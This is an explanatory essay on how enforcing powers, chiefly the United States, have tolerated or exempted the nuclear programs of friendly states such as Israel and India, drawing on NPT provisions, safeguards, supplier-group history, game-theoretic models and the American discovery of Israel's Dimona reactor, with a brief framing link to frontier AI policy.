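# Great-power accommodation of friendly states' strategic programs, from Israel to India to frontier AI

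## The nuclear rules and the states left outside them

Accommodation is an enforcing power's decision to tolerate or legalize a dangerous technology program that its own rules would forbid. An enforcing power is a state that is able, and at least sometimes willing, to punish others for breaking a rule. The best-known cases involve the United States and nuclear weapons. Washington has long opposed the spread of these weapons and has cut off aid and trade to countries that pursued them. But in 1969 it reached a secret understanding with Israel that left Israel's undeclared weapons in place, and in 2008 it opened civil nuclear trade to India, which had built an arsenal and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

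Both decisions raise the question of whether a leading power that excuses a friend brings a cooperative partner into the rules or weakens them. A country that already has the bomb is unlikely to give it up, and while it stays outside the rules it has no obligation to accept inspections or control its exports. Bringing it partway in may be worth a concession. But governments that gave up the option of a bomb can see that others kept it and faced few penalties. Miller and Scheinman made both arguments in *Israel, India, and Pakistan*, an article from the George W. Bush years. They wanted the three countries drawn further into export controls and arms-control treaties, but they thought Washington's habit of "managing" those arsenals, instead of trying to reverse them, weakened the norm against the bomb.

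The question now arises for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to treat the most capable ("frontier") AI systems as a strategic technology, and some strategists propose threatening sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance through AI. If a friendly state began building a frontier system, a power that had adopted this policy would have to decide whether the threat applied to friends.

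### Two routes to bomb material

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, whose atoms split and release neutrons that split further atoms in a chain reaction. The two most important kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that a weapon needs. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which has a slightly different mass and nearly identical chemistry, so separating the two is difficult and expensive. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more. An operator can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make bomb material instead of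 reactor fuel.

Plutonium barely occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when neutrons strike uranium fuel, and must then be extracted from the spent fuel, which is called reprocessing. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because uranium and plutonium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the plant needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Reactors that slow their neutrons with graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) are especially good at producing the plutonium that weapon designers prefer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, reports that international inspectors assume just eight kilograms is enough for a first-generation bomb.

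A nuclear program's equipment does not reveal its purpose. India took the plutonium route to a bomb, using a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied for peaceful use. At about the same time, a scientist working for Pakistan took the uranium route by stealing enrichment know-how from a civil project in the Netherlands. Mark Hibbs describes both cases in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, ed., 2021) and adds that suppliers did not fully grasp how much harm peaceful nuclear exports could do until these events.

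### The treaty bargain and its cutoff date

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes online, opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Five of its eleven articles set out the bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. States without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them (Article II) and to accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear work (Article III). In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy and a claim to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge (Article IV). States with nuclear weapons promise not to pass them on or help others get them (Article I). All parties promise to negotiate in good faith toward ending the arms race and toward disarmament (Article VI).

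The treaty forbids nuclear weapons but, as Hickey (2021) points out in *Breaking down the jargon*, does not prohibit enrichment or reprocessing. A member can therefore go a long way toward a bomb without violating the treaty, as long as it keeps the material under inspection and out of weapons.

A state's side of the bargain depends on when it first exploded a nuclear device. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a device before 1 January 1967, regardless of its conduct, form of government or security threats. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. India exploded its first device seven years after the cutoff, and Israel has never openly tested one. According to a tutorial on the treaty by NTI, a US nonproliferation organization, India, Israel and Pakistan could join only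 by eliminating their arsenals and opening all their nuclear material to inspection. South Africa joined on these terms in 1991, after dismantling about half a dozen bombs.

Washington could not move the date by itself. Under Article VIII, an amendment takes effect only after a majority of the parties ratify it, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that carries out the inspections. Any one of the five or of those board members can therefore block a change. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, writing in Squassoni's collection, thinks that members could still amend the treaty to bring in nuclear-armed outsiders such as India. The Bush administration opposed doing so, and Miller and Scheinman quote Assistant Secretary of State John Wolf rejecting any change that would give the outsiders a different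 status. With the treaty closed, a power that wants to accommodate one of them has to go around it, through silence, domestic law or trade rules.

Much would be lost if the bargain failed. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as twenty-five more states might have the bomb within a decade. Nine have it today, and most observers give the NPT much of the credit, according to the introduction to Squassoni's collection. The treaty has 190 members, or 191 for those who still count North Korea, the only country to have announced its withdrawal. But the members are divided. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that their latest five-yearly review ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The United States blamed Iran, and Iran accused the nuclear-armed members and their allies of ignoring their own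 duty to disarm.

### What the inspectors check

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* describes three kinds of agreement, which differ in how much they cover. Non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT sign comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in the country. The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements, under which they list some civil facilities and the IAEA chooses among them. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only the reactors, plants and materials named in them.

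Under an item-specific agreement, inspectors do not see anything a holdout state leaves off the list, and the list can be very short. At the end of 2020, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, the agency's list for Israel had one research reactor. India's had ten power reactors, three fuel fabrication plants and two storage sites.

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field. For 75 of those states, it could conclude that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it concluded only that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful use. That finding is accurate, but it does not cover the three countries' weapons programs.

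The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, does not close the gap. A state with a comprehensive agreement must accept the whole protocol or none of it, but the IAEA explains that states with item-specific agreements may choose which measures to accept. When a holdout state "accepts safeguards" as part of a deal, it therefore commits to much less than Japan or Brazil would, and which facilities the agreement covers matters more than the fact that the state signed it.

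### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a Canadian-supplied research reactor that needed American heavy water to run. Canada and the United States had supplied the reactor and the heavy water under lax safeguards, according to *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), from the National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified papers.

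India had never signed the NPT and so had not broken it, but it had made a promise about the heavy water. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable of 18 May 1974, recalled that India had agreed in 1956 to use it for research into atomic energy and its use for peaceful purposes. Indian officials held that "any peaceful purposes" could include explosives. In papers published by the National Security Archive, American officials called India's plans "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability. The American reading seems the better one, since a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and the NPT already put "other nuclear explosive devices" under the same ban as weapons. But the United States and Canada had supplied the goods without getting India to accept wording that settled the point.

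The test exposed weaknesses in the export rules as well. Exporting countries had set up the Zangger Committee in 1971 to work out what the treaty required of them. The committee drew up a "trigger list" of goods and set conditions for their sale. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created* lists three: the buyer had to promise not to use the goods in explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on them, and impose the same terms on any resale. But the trigger list left out enrichment and reprocessing technology. France, a major exporter, had also joined neither the committee nor the treaty, and other sellers feared that it would undercut them by selling without safeguards.

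Secretary of State Henry Kissinger responded by proposing a new group whose members would not have to belong to the NPT. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) traces the negotiation through State Department files. Officials believed that West Germany and Japan would stay away if France did. The French worried that poorer countries would see the group as a cartel. They insisted that decisions be made by consensus, that meetings be confidential and that existing contracts be unaffected, and Kissinger agreed. Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany met in London in April 1975 and completed guidelines that November. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

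The guidelines required safeguards on trigger-list goods and urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They were not legally binding, and each government applied them for itself. George Vest, a senior State Department official who helped found the group, told Kissinger that they closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. The guidelines also left out dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial items with a nuclear application. Pakistan's buyers were soon shopping for these in Britain. The group's standards have since grown to cover such goods (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

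The largest dispute was over which facilities a buyer had to open to inspection. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which a customer puts all its nuclear facilities under the IAEA before it can buy anything. France would accept safeguards only on the goods sold, because full scope amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that had refused it. Kissinger let the matter drop because he did not want to lose French cooperation. The group adopted full scope only after the 1990–91 Gulf crisis, when the extent of Iraq's secret program became known. From then on, the rule restricted India's purchases from the world's reactor makers. Because the group works by consensus, the United States needed every member's assent to lift the rule for India in 2008.

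### The three holdout states

India, Israel and Pakistan are the holdout states, countries with nuclear weapons that never joined the NPT. South Sudan has not joined either, but it has no known nuclear ambitions. North Korea differs because it joined and then left.

Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and, in the view of the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a Washington think tank, seeks no prestige from them. India and Pakistan tested theirs in May 1998, declared themselves nuclear-weapon states and pressed suppliers to lift their embargoes.

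A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The three holdouts broke a widely held norm but no treaty promise when they built nuclear weapons. Iran, by contrast, is a member, and its pledge under Article II is still in force. Miller and Scheinman criticize Washington's tolerance of Israel but accept that Israel's case and Iran's are not legally equivalent. The Carnegie Endowment likewise accepts that the holdouts have a sovereign "right" to their weapons, but argues that their position outside the rules undermines global security.

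The distinction lets an enforcing power excuse a friendly state that never signed the treaty and still maintain that it has overlooked no violation. Egypt, which signed the treaty and borders Israel, has less reason to be reassured, because the same reasoning implies that it made a mistake by signing.

States outside the treaty can differ in how they treat the rest of the rules. France joined the NPT only in 1992 but belonged to the NSG from the beginning, and Miller and Scheinman offer it as proof that a country can keep an independent arsenal and still help to stop others from getting one. By contrast, enrichment technology went from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran. The French example makes the holdouts' position look somewhat better than it is, because France had tested before 1967 and, unlike them, could join whenever it liked and keep its bombs.

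### Toleration, exemption and help

A power that accepts a friendly state's program can overlook it, change the rules in that state's favor, or assist it. The NPT treats these options very differently.

Toleration means that the enforcing power stops pressing a state and does not punish it. No article of the treaty obliges members to punish a state that never joined, so toleration alone does not breach the treaty. Article I comes closest to setting a limit. It forbids nuclear-weapon states to "encourage" anyone else to acquire the bomb, but whether decades of silence amount to encouragement is open to interpretation.

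A formal exemption is a published change in law or trade rules that gives one named state what the rules deny to others. Article III of the NPT allows members to sell nuclear material and equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes only under safeguards. Canada and France in effect disagreed about how far those safeguards had to reach. France held that a supplier could sell India a reactor and inspect only that reactor. The full-scope rule prohibited this, but it comes from the suppliers rather than the treaty, so they could waive it without changing the NPT.

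Article I prohibits nuclear-weapon states from helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear explosives. The treaty counts only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so the prohibition covers help to India, Israel and Pakistan even though they have nuclear arsenals. On paper, then, the United States may ignore an Israeli bomb or sell India a safeguarded power reactor, but it may not help either country build a warhead. This distinction is harder to maintain in practice. Canada and the United States regarded the CIRUS reactor as civil cooperation, but it produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, which neither had intended.

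## Why an enforcing power makes exceptions

The NPT leaves room for exceptions but does not explain why Washington would want to make them. Political scientists have built formal models of which states accept the nuclear rules, which stay out and which bear the burden of enforcement. These models explain fairly well why Israel and India stayed out, but less well why the United States later stopped punishing the two countries.

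### Why two rivals enforced one rule

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) used a game-theoretic model to argue that two long-standing scholarly accounts of the NPT are incomplete. Scholars had described the treaty either as a cartel, in which the United States and the Soviet Union forced unequal terms on everyone else, or as a grand bargain that all parties entered willingly.

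A pure cartel would demand too much of the superpowers, because they would have to coerce every country capable of building a bomb. A purely voluntary bargain would leave some states out. Most governments would rather have few nuclear powers than many, and will abstain if their rivals do, but a few want the bomb whatever the wider consequences. If those few get it, the countries that abstained are left at a disadvantage. In the model, the rules hold when most states comply willingly and the superpowers jointly coerce the rest. The superpowers are able to coerce a handful of states, and doing so makes it safe for everyone else to abstain.

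In a roundtable on *Stopping the Bomb*, a 2018 book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller (not the Miller who wrote with Scheinman), Coe explains why Washington and Moscow would cooperate to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even though they were enemies (Saunders, Coe and colleagues 2019). If Washington let its friends have nuclear weapons, Moscow would do the same for its own friends. Neither side would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over clients that no longer needed their protection. President Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor might prompt Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with a bomb. American officials later feared that South Korea's program might lead Moscow or Beijing to arm North Korea.

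According to Coe and Vaynman, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients acquire nuclear weapons until well into the 1960s. That changed after France and China acquired the bomb and became much harder for their patrons to manage. Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' resulting cooperation against proliferation "collusion" because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden.

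To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman assembled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the NPT, and they report that the reactions fit their predictions. They also document both superpowers pressing reluctant states to sign, responding together to suspicious nuclear activity, and declining to help countries that wanted a bomb. Coe adds in the roundtable that they found Washington opposed nuclear weapons for every state after the mid-1960s, including some that had aroused suspicion but never sought them. That finding, which covers Israel, is compatible with the 1969 understanding because a government can oppose a program for years and then settle for something less than stopping it.

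Miller offers a different reason for a rule that covers friends as well as enemies. In the 1950s American officials seriously considered letting certain allies have the bomb. Miller argues that China's test in 1964 convinced them that each new nuclear state would lead others to follow, so they could not confine the spread to friends. Coe doubts that these "domino" effects were so strong. The United States stopped most other countries from getting the bomb even after six had succeeded, from the Soviet Union to India, so it presumably could have done the same after allowing a few friends to have it. But in Coe's view, it could not keep Moscow from making exceptions for others.

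The disagreement affects how much secrecy would help with any later exception. If Miller is right, the danger is that other countries will want what the friend has, and the friend can reduce that danger by hiding its weapons. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the danger is a rival great power, which is harder to hide weapons from because it has its own spies.

Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, thinks both explanations give nonproliferation too central a role. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), he argues that the superpowers came together because the Soviet Union could now strike the United States, which made it urgent for both to stabilize Europe and above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb. On this reading, the nuclear rules were partly a by-product of détente. Unlike a model that divides the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states, Nuti's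 account explains why both governments cared intensely about some countries and much less about others.

### Sorting states by the cost of compliance

Coe and Vaynman explain who does the enforcing. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) assumes that the nuclear powers cooperate, treats them as a single actor, and asks how they should deal with all other states.

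Verdier's model starts from pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. Let *z* be what a state gains from having the bomb when its rival does not, and *c* the cost of building it. Each rival is tempted to arm, and if both do, each has paid *c* for no advantage. The nuclear powers step in with a contract. They offer a reward *a* to a state that joins and disarms, and threaten a punishment *d* if it refuses. A state whose rival has disarmed gets *a* by joining and *z* − *c* − *d* by staying out, so it joins if

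*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*.

The state must also prefer honest membership to cheating. If *q* is the chance that inspectors miss a violation and *s* is the penalty when they catch one, the reward has to satisfy a further condition:

*a* ≥ (*z* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) − *s*.

If inspectors miss half of all violations, the first term doubles, so weak inspection makes every member harder to keep. A heavier punishment for staying out also brings in states that badly wanted the bomb and are the most tempted to cheat, so the powers then have to raise the penalty for cheating as well.

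Enforcing powers can reward states for compliance through one treaty or through separate deals. A treaty takes a single negotiation, but it offers every state the same terms and so gives some states more than they needed to join. Separate deals give each state only what it needs, but each requires its own negotiation. Verdier shows that when negotiating is moderately burdensome, enforcing powers do best by offering a treaty to states that find compliance easy, adding a side payment for those that find it harder, and excluding and punishing those that would demand too much.

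To illustrate the sorting with invented numbers, suppose the treaty is worth 3 to any member and the nuclear powers would pay at most 4 on top of that. A state's "compliance cost" is everything it gives up by not having the bomb, minus the money it saves. A state with a compliance cost of 2 comes out 1 ahead, so it signs without extra payment. A state with a cost of 5 is 2 short, so the powers pay the difference and it signs. A state with a cost of 9 is 6 short, which is more than its membership is worth to the powers, so they leave it out.

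Real countries fit this pattern reasonably well. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco were at peace with their neighbors and ratified quickly. Sweden had the means to build a bomb, but Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States in 1963 that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. The treaty largely settled that question. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, Washington threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country. The sale fell through. Neither the treaty nor private deals could win over some states, including Israel, India and Pakistan. Verdier tested the argument against NPT membership data and reports a statistical relation between a country's compliance costs, the incentives it received and its decision to join.

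### The puzzle of the unpunished outsider

Verdier argues that a power excludes and punishes high-cost states. The treatment of India fit this account from its 1974 nuclear test until 2008, when the United States opened nuclear trade to it. Israel fits even less well, because Washington stopped pressing it to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as early as 1969.

In Verdier's model, a punishment that fails to move one state can still influence others. In the invented example above, with a punishment worth 1 added for any state that stays out, the state with a cost of 9 is still 5 short and not worth paying to join. A fourth state, with a cost of 8, is 4 short, so the powers pay it and it signs. But if the other states see the state with a cost of 9 go unpunished and conclude that they would be spared too, the fourth state's shortfall rises to 5 and the powers lose it. The state with a cost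 of 5 still joins, but the powers must pay it 2 instead of 1. Exempting a country that would never have joined can therefore lose the powers another member and raise what they pay to those that remain.

An enforcing power needs some reason to accept that loss, and Verdier's model leaves little room for one. It makes the simplifying assumptions that every country's disarmament is equally valuable to the nuclear powers and that punishing any country does them equal harm. Neither assumption holds for friends. A friend's bomb is less threatening than an enemy's and may help to deter a shared adversary, while sanctions against a friend can damage an alliance. Suppose that punishing an outsider gives the enforcing power a benefit of 2 by deterring others, but does it harm of 1 if the outsider is an enemy and 3 if it is a friend. The power will punish the enemy and excuse the friend, even if it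 wishes that neither had the bomb. It also has a motive to keep the friend's weapons secret, because the exception then weakens deterrence less.

Historical research supports something like this, although scholars disagree about how to describe it. The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller studied Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, which were all friendly to the United States during the Cold War. They found that Washington tried to stop each nuclear program, failed, and then asked the government not to test or declare its weapons. They see this as a continuation of nonproliferation policy, because an open test would have done more than a hidden arsenal to provoke neighbors and discredit American efforts elsewhere. Bell (2023) likewise treats the deals that kept these three arsenals hidden as successes of American policy.

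Nuti replies that Washington struck these bargains because dealing with the Soviet Union was more urgent. Pakistan is the clearest example. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said of American objections to Pakistan's program that "we will now set that aside for the time being." Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald, suspects that Washington would have gone further against all three countries if they had been less strategically important. Both sides can be right about the facts, since the United States cared enough about the spread of nuclear weapons to ask for restraint on testing but settled for that restraint because other strategic goals mattered more.

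The Soviet Union, despite its very different political system, made the same kind of exception for the same kind of reason, which suggests that the pattern was not peculiar to American politics. Nuti draws on work by the historian Balazs Szalontai, who found that Moscow resented India's criticism of the NPT in 1967 and 1968 because it might encourage West Germany to stay out. By the time India tested in 1974, West Germany had signed, and a nuclear India looked useful against China. Moscow did not criticize the test. Bustamante (2024), in *Competition, Collusion, and Inclusion*, reaches the related conclusion that outsiders get into the great-power and nuclear "clubs" when the members are competing with each other, since some member expects to benefit from the newcomer, and stay out when the members collude.

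Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that enforcement grew stronger after the Cold War, because holdouts could no longer exploit the rivalry between Washington and Moscow and the United States could press them harder. This suggests that enforcement did not depend on the two superpowers working together. But a sole superpower can also make exceptions more freely, because no rival superpower can respond with exceptions of its own. That may help explain the timing of the offer to India, which Nuti attributes to the Bush administration's priorities after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

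Those conditions have since changed. A January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, describes a growing arms race among the United States, Russia and China that is weakening the tools once used against would-be nuclear states. If Coe and Vaynman are right, this makes exceptions riskier, because rivals again have the means and the motive to match them.

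### Self-interest and the charge of "nuclear apartheid"

In a 2015 article that Maddux and Macdonald discuss, the historian Francis Gavin uses the term "inhibition" for the American effort to prevent other states from getting independent nuclear forces and, where that fails, to reverse or limit the damage. Gavin regards it as a third aim of American strategy since 1945, alongside containing communism and promoting open markets. Washington pursued it against friends and enemies, through treaties, threats and security guarantees. Gavin thinks it did so out of national interest, because nuclear weapons let weaker countries resist American power. He sees any benefit to global security as a welcome by-product.

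Reviewers accept much of this but question how consistent the policy was. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, points out that the Johnson administration claimed in its background papers that every government since the Second World War had worked to prevent the spread of the bomb. The papers left out Atoms for Peace, the 1950s program through which the United States promoted civil nuclear technology abroad. Macdonald warns that if alliances, civil nuclear aid and weapons stationed on allied soil all count as inhibition, it is hard to say what would not count.

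Gavin's critics can accept that the policy was self-interested, since they object to it for that reason. Craig and Ruzicka (2013), in *The Nonproliferation Complex*, argue that the great powers turned a promise of disarmament into a means of keeping everyone else weaker. In their view, states without the bomb had a chance to resist in 1995, when the Cold War was over and the NPT was due to expire. Those states could have made renewal conditional on disarmament, but they extended the treaty indefinitely instead. After that, as the political scientist Richard Betts put it, the NPT was "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so." Craig and Ruzicka add that the system provides a standing justification for war, citing the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

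Indian officials called the hierarchy "nuclear apartheid." Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the 1998 tests in an essay titled *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In a 2001 article on the phrase, the political scientist Shampa Biswas took the charge of racial inequality seriously but criticized the Hindu nationalist government for using it to rally support at home while practicing exclusions of its own. The historian Jayita Sarkar asks in Saunders and colleagues why the Chinese and Indian tests alarmed Washington so much more than the British and French ones, or Israel's bomb. China's test was alarming partly because China was poor, and its success showed that a country could build a bomb without much industry. This does not explain why Washington was calm about Israel's bomb.

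Defenders of the hierarchy say that it benefits the countries at the bottom too. Joseph Nye, a Harvard scholar who had worked on nonproliferation in the Carter administration, argued in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) that both spreading the weapons more evenly and abolishing them would raise the risk of nuclear war. He concluded that unequal possession could be acceptable if the owners kept the weapons only for self-defense, took special care to avoid using them, respected other states' independence and worked to rely on them less. Coe and Vaynman's model lends this some support, since it implies that most members prefer the rules to a world of many nuclear states. Erlander's Sweden, for example, hoped that a great-power agreement would spare it the decision about whether to build nuclear weapons.

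The critics answer that these countries accepted a bargain that the nuclear-weapon states did not keep. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that at the 2026 review conference, the five recognized nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament talks, and of milder requests for transparency. That does not appear to meet Nye's last condition. Ahmed and Khan, writing in a Pakistani journal, blame the regime's decline on such unfulfilled bargains, selective enforcement, and "exclusive arrangements." Pakistan has an obvious interest in that argument because it never received terms like India's.

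Exceptions for friends are harder to defend than the original inequality. The NPT's cutoff date is arbitrary, but it applies to everyone, and Nye's conditions concern how a country handles its weapons, not whether it is friendly with Washington. India's conduct also weakens the charge of nuclear apartheid. For decades its governments condemned the division of the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, but in 2008 India accepted an exemption that left that division in place for everyone else.

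## Finding out what a friend is building and who is helping

The United States identified Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, late in 1960, about three years after France had agreed to supply it. American scientists then visited the site eight times but never found the underground plant that extracted plutonium for weapons.

### What France supplied

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, began exploring a nuclear program in 1955 and put Shimon Peres, the 32-year-old director general of the Defense Ministry, in charge. Ernst Bergmann, who chaired Israel's atomic energy commission, wanted the country to rely on its own scientists, but Peres preferred to buy as complete a package as possible from abroad, as Cohen and Burr recount in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (2015), a collection of declassified documents.

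Israel tried the United States first. In July 1956 Bergmann asked the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for help with a 10-megawatt reactor and for ten tons of heavy water. The AEC was willing, but only under stricter safeguards, because the reactor could produce plutonium. Israel dropped the request. It did accept a one-megawatt research reactor at Soreq under Atoms for Peace, and that reactor later served as camouflage for the larger project. The AEC's conditions kept American equipment out of the weapons program, but Israel continued the program with suppliers that required weaker safeguards.

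France had strategic reasons to help Israel. Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal in the summer of 1956 gave the two countries a common enemy. In September their atomic energy commissions agreed on the sale of a small research reactor, and in October political leaders approved it at Sèvres, at the end of the secret conference where they planned the attack on Egypt. After the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against the attackers during the fighting, France became more determined to build its own bomb and agreed to help Israel do the same. Perkovich (2006), in *The Sampson Option*, a review of a book by the Israeli journalist Michael Karpin, adds that some French nuclear officials also had a personal motive, which was to make amends for the Vichy government's part in the Holocaust.

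Peres signed a much larger deal in October 1957. The small research reactor had become a big plutonium producer, comparable to France's G-1 reactor at Marcoule. Israel also needed a reprocessing plant, which it bought separately from the French company Saint-Gobain, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). The plant extended six stories underground. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call it a secret within a secret because very few people in France or Israel knew of it.

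The heavy water came from Norway, which agreed in February 1959 to sell 20 tons. The Norwegian company Noratom had earlier sold the water to Britain, which no longer needed it. Noratom bought it back and had it shipped straight from Britain to Israel, so the company did not have to apply for a Norwegian export license. Norway's Foreign Ministry insisted on a pledge of peaceful use and a right to inspect, but at least one senior Norwegian had good reason to doubt the pledge. Gunnar Randers, who directed Norway's atomic energy institute, had written in August 1957 that the Israelis wanted the water for a 40-megawatt "production reactor."

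Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958 and twice in the next two years ordered an end to French help. Perkovich writes that key nuclear officials ignored the orders. Under a compromise, the French government stopped its own construction work on the reactor, but private French companies kept their contracts. One of them, Saint-Gobain, was building the reprocessing plant, so work could continue on the part of the project with the clearest military purpose. The company finished the plant around 1965, and Israel began producing plutonium the following year.

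### How Washington found the reactor

American officials had several clues by 1958. In March the State Department told its embassy in Tel Aviv that it urgently needed information on Israel's atomic work, and cited a newspaper report that France was supplying uranium. In April Bergmann assured an American diplomat that Israel and France only exchanged information, but he also mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor. American analysts assumed he meant Soreq. The State Department filed the exchange under research and development, where anyone looking for nuclear intelligence was unlikely to find it.

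That same year an American U-2 spy plane photographed a long fence, new roads and digging near Dimona. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, later recalled that analysts judged the site "probably" nuclear and that the center's director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, then head of the AEC. By his account neither man reacted, and he thought this meant Eisenhower wanted Israel to have the bomb. Their remembered silence is weak evidence of that, especially since Eisenhower pressed for international inspection of Dimona in December 1960. Cohen and Burr leave open whether the president had earlier chosen to ignore the site.

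Another clue came in June 1959, when Norwegian officials told a visiting AEC official about the heavy-water sale, though not its size. The American embassy in Oslo sent a record to Washington, but it reached only mid-level officials at the State Department and the AEC. Senior officials did not see it until December 1960.

The first explicit report of the reactor came in late July 1960, when an employee of the American firm that had installed the Soreq reactor told diplomats he had heard from an Israeli oil executive that French workers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba. The CIA drew up technical questions, which the State Department sent out as a routine request. In Paris, a French atomic energy official flatly denied any such project. In September the American ambassador's party flew near the site by helicopter and asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli Treasury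 official, improvised, saying it was a textile plant. Other Israelis called it an agricultural station, a metallurgical laboratory or a weather station.

Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer from the University of Michigan, visited Israel that autumn as a guest of its atomic energy commission. He noticed that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects required, and heard that one laboratory expected to work with grams of plutonium. On 8 December American intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of Dimona. Newspapers reported the story within days, and on 21 December Ben-Gurion told parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research.

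France's foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, admitted to Secretary of State Christian Herter that France had helped Israel build a copy of the Marcoule plant, and said that France would receive any plutonium it produced. When Herter asked who was paying, Couve replied he assumed the money came from the United States. Herter took this to mean that Israel had diverted American government aid or private donations.

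In a review drafted in January 1961, American intelligence officials judged that they could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. Separate government offices had held most of the important information but had not shared it with each other. Cohen and Burr suggest that if Washington had discovered the project a year or two sooner, it might have ended it by putting pressure on France and Norway. Pressure seems more likely to have worked on Norway, which had not yet agreed to the sale in 1958 and feared embarrassment if it became public. It might not have worked on France, since de Gaulle could not get his own officials to stop helping.

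### The eight visits to Dimona

President Kennedy made an American visit to Dimona a condition of normal relations with Israel. Cohen and Burr report in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that two AEC scientists toured the unfinished complex in May 1961 and were "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them." Their hosts mentioned that modifications could later double the reactor's power, which would also have increased its plutonium output. The scientists treated this as ordinary engineering caution. But later that year, American intelligence analysts estimated that Israel intended at least to be able to build weapons promptly once it decided to.

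The next visit, in September 1962, lasted about 40 minutes. Two AEC scientists had come to inspect Soreq, and their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, offered to stop at Dimona while driving them back from the Dead Sea. They saw only part of the site and were unsure whether they were there as guests or inspectors. The Israelis invited them back the next morning, but accepting would have delayed their departure by four days. Ne'eman later described the stop as a trick to relieve American pressure for a formal visit. The State Department nevertheless told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visit had confirmed Israel's account.

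In 1963 Kennedy demanded visits to Israel's Dimona reactor every six months. The interval was based on how often a reactor's fuel would be replaced, according to State Department papers documented by the National Security Archive. An operator using the reactor for research would replace the fuel about every two years, but one who wanted as much plutonium as possible for weapons would do so about every six months, so annual visitors could miss a whole production cycle. Kennedy warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol, Ben-Gurion's successor, accepted regular visits in principle but never committed to the schedule, and from 1964 the Americans came about once a year.

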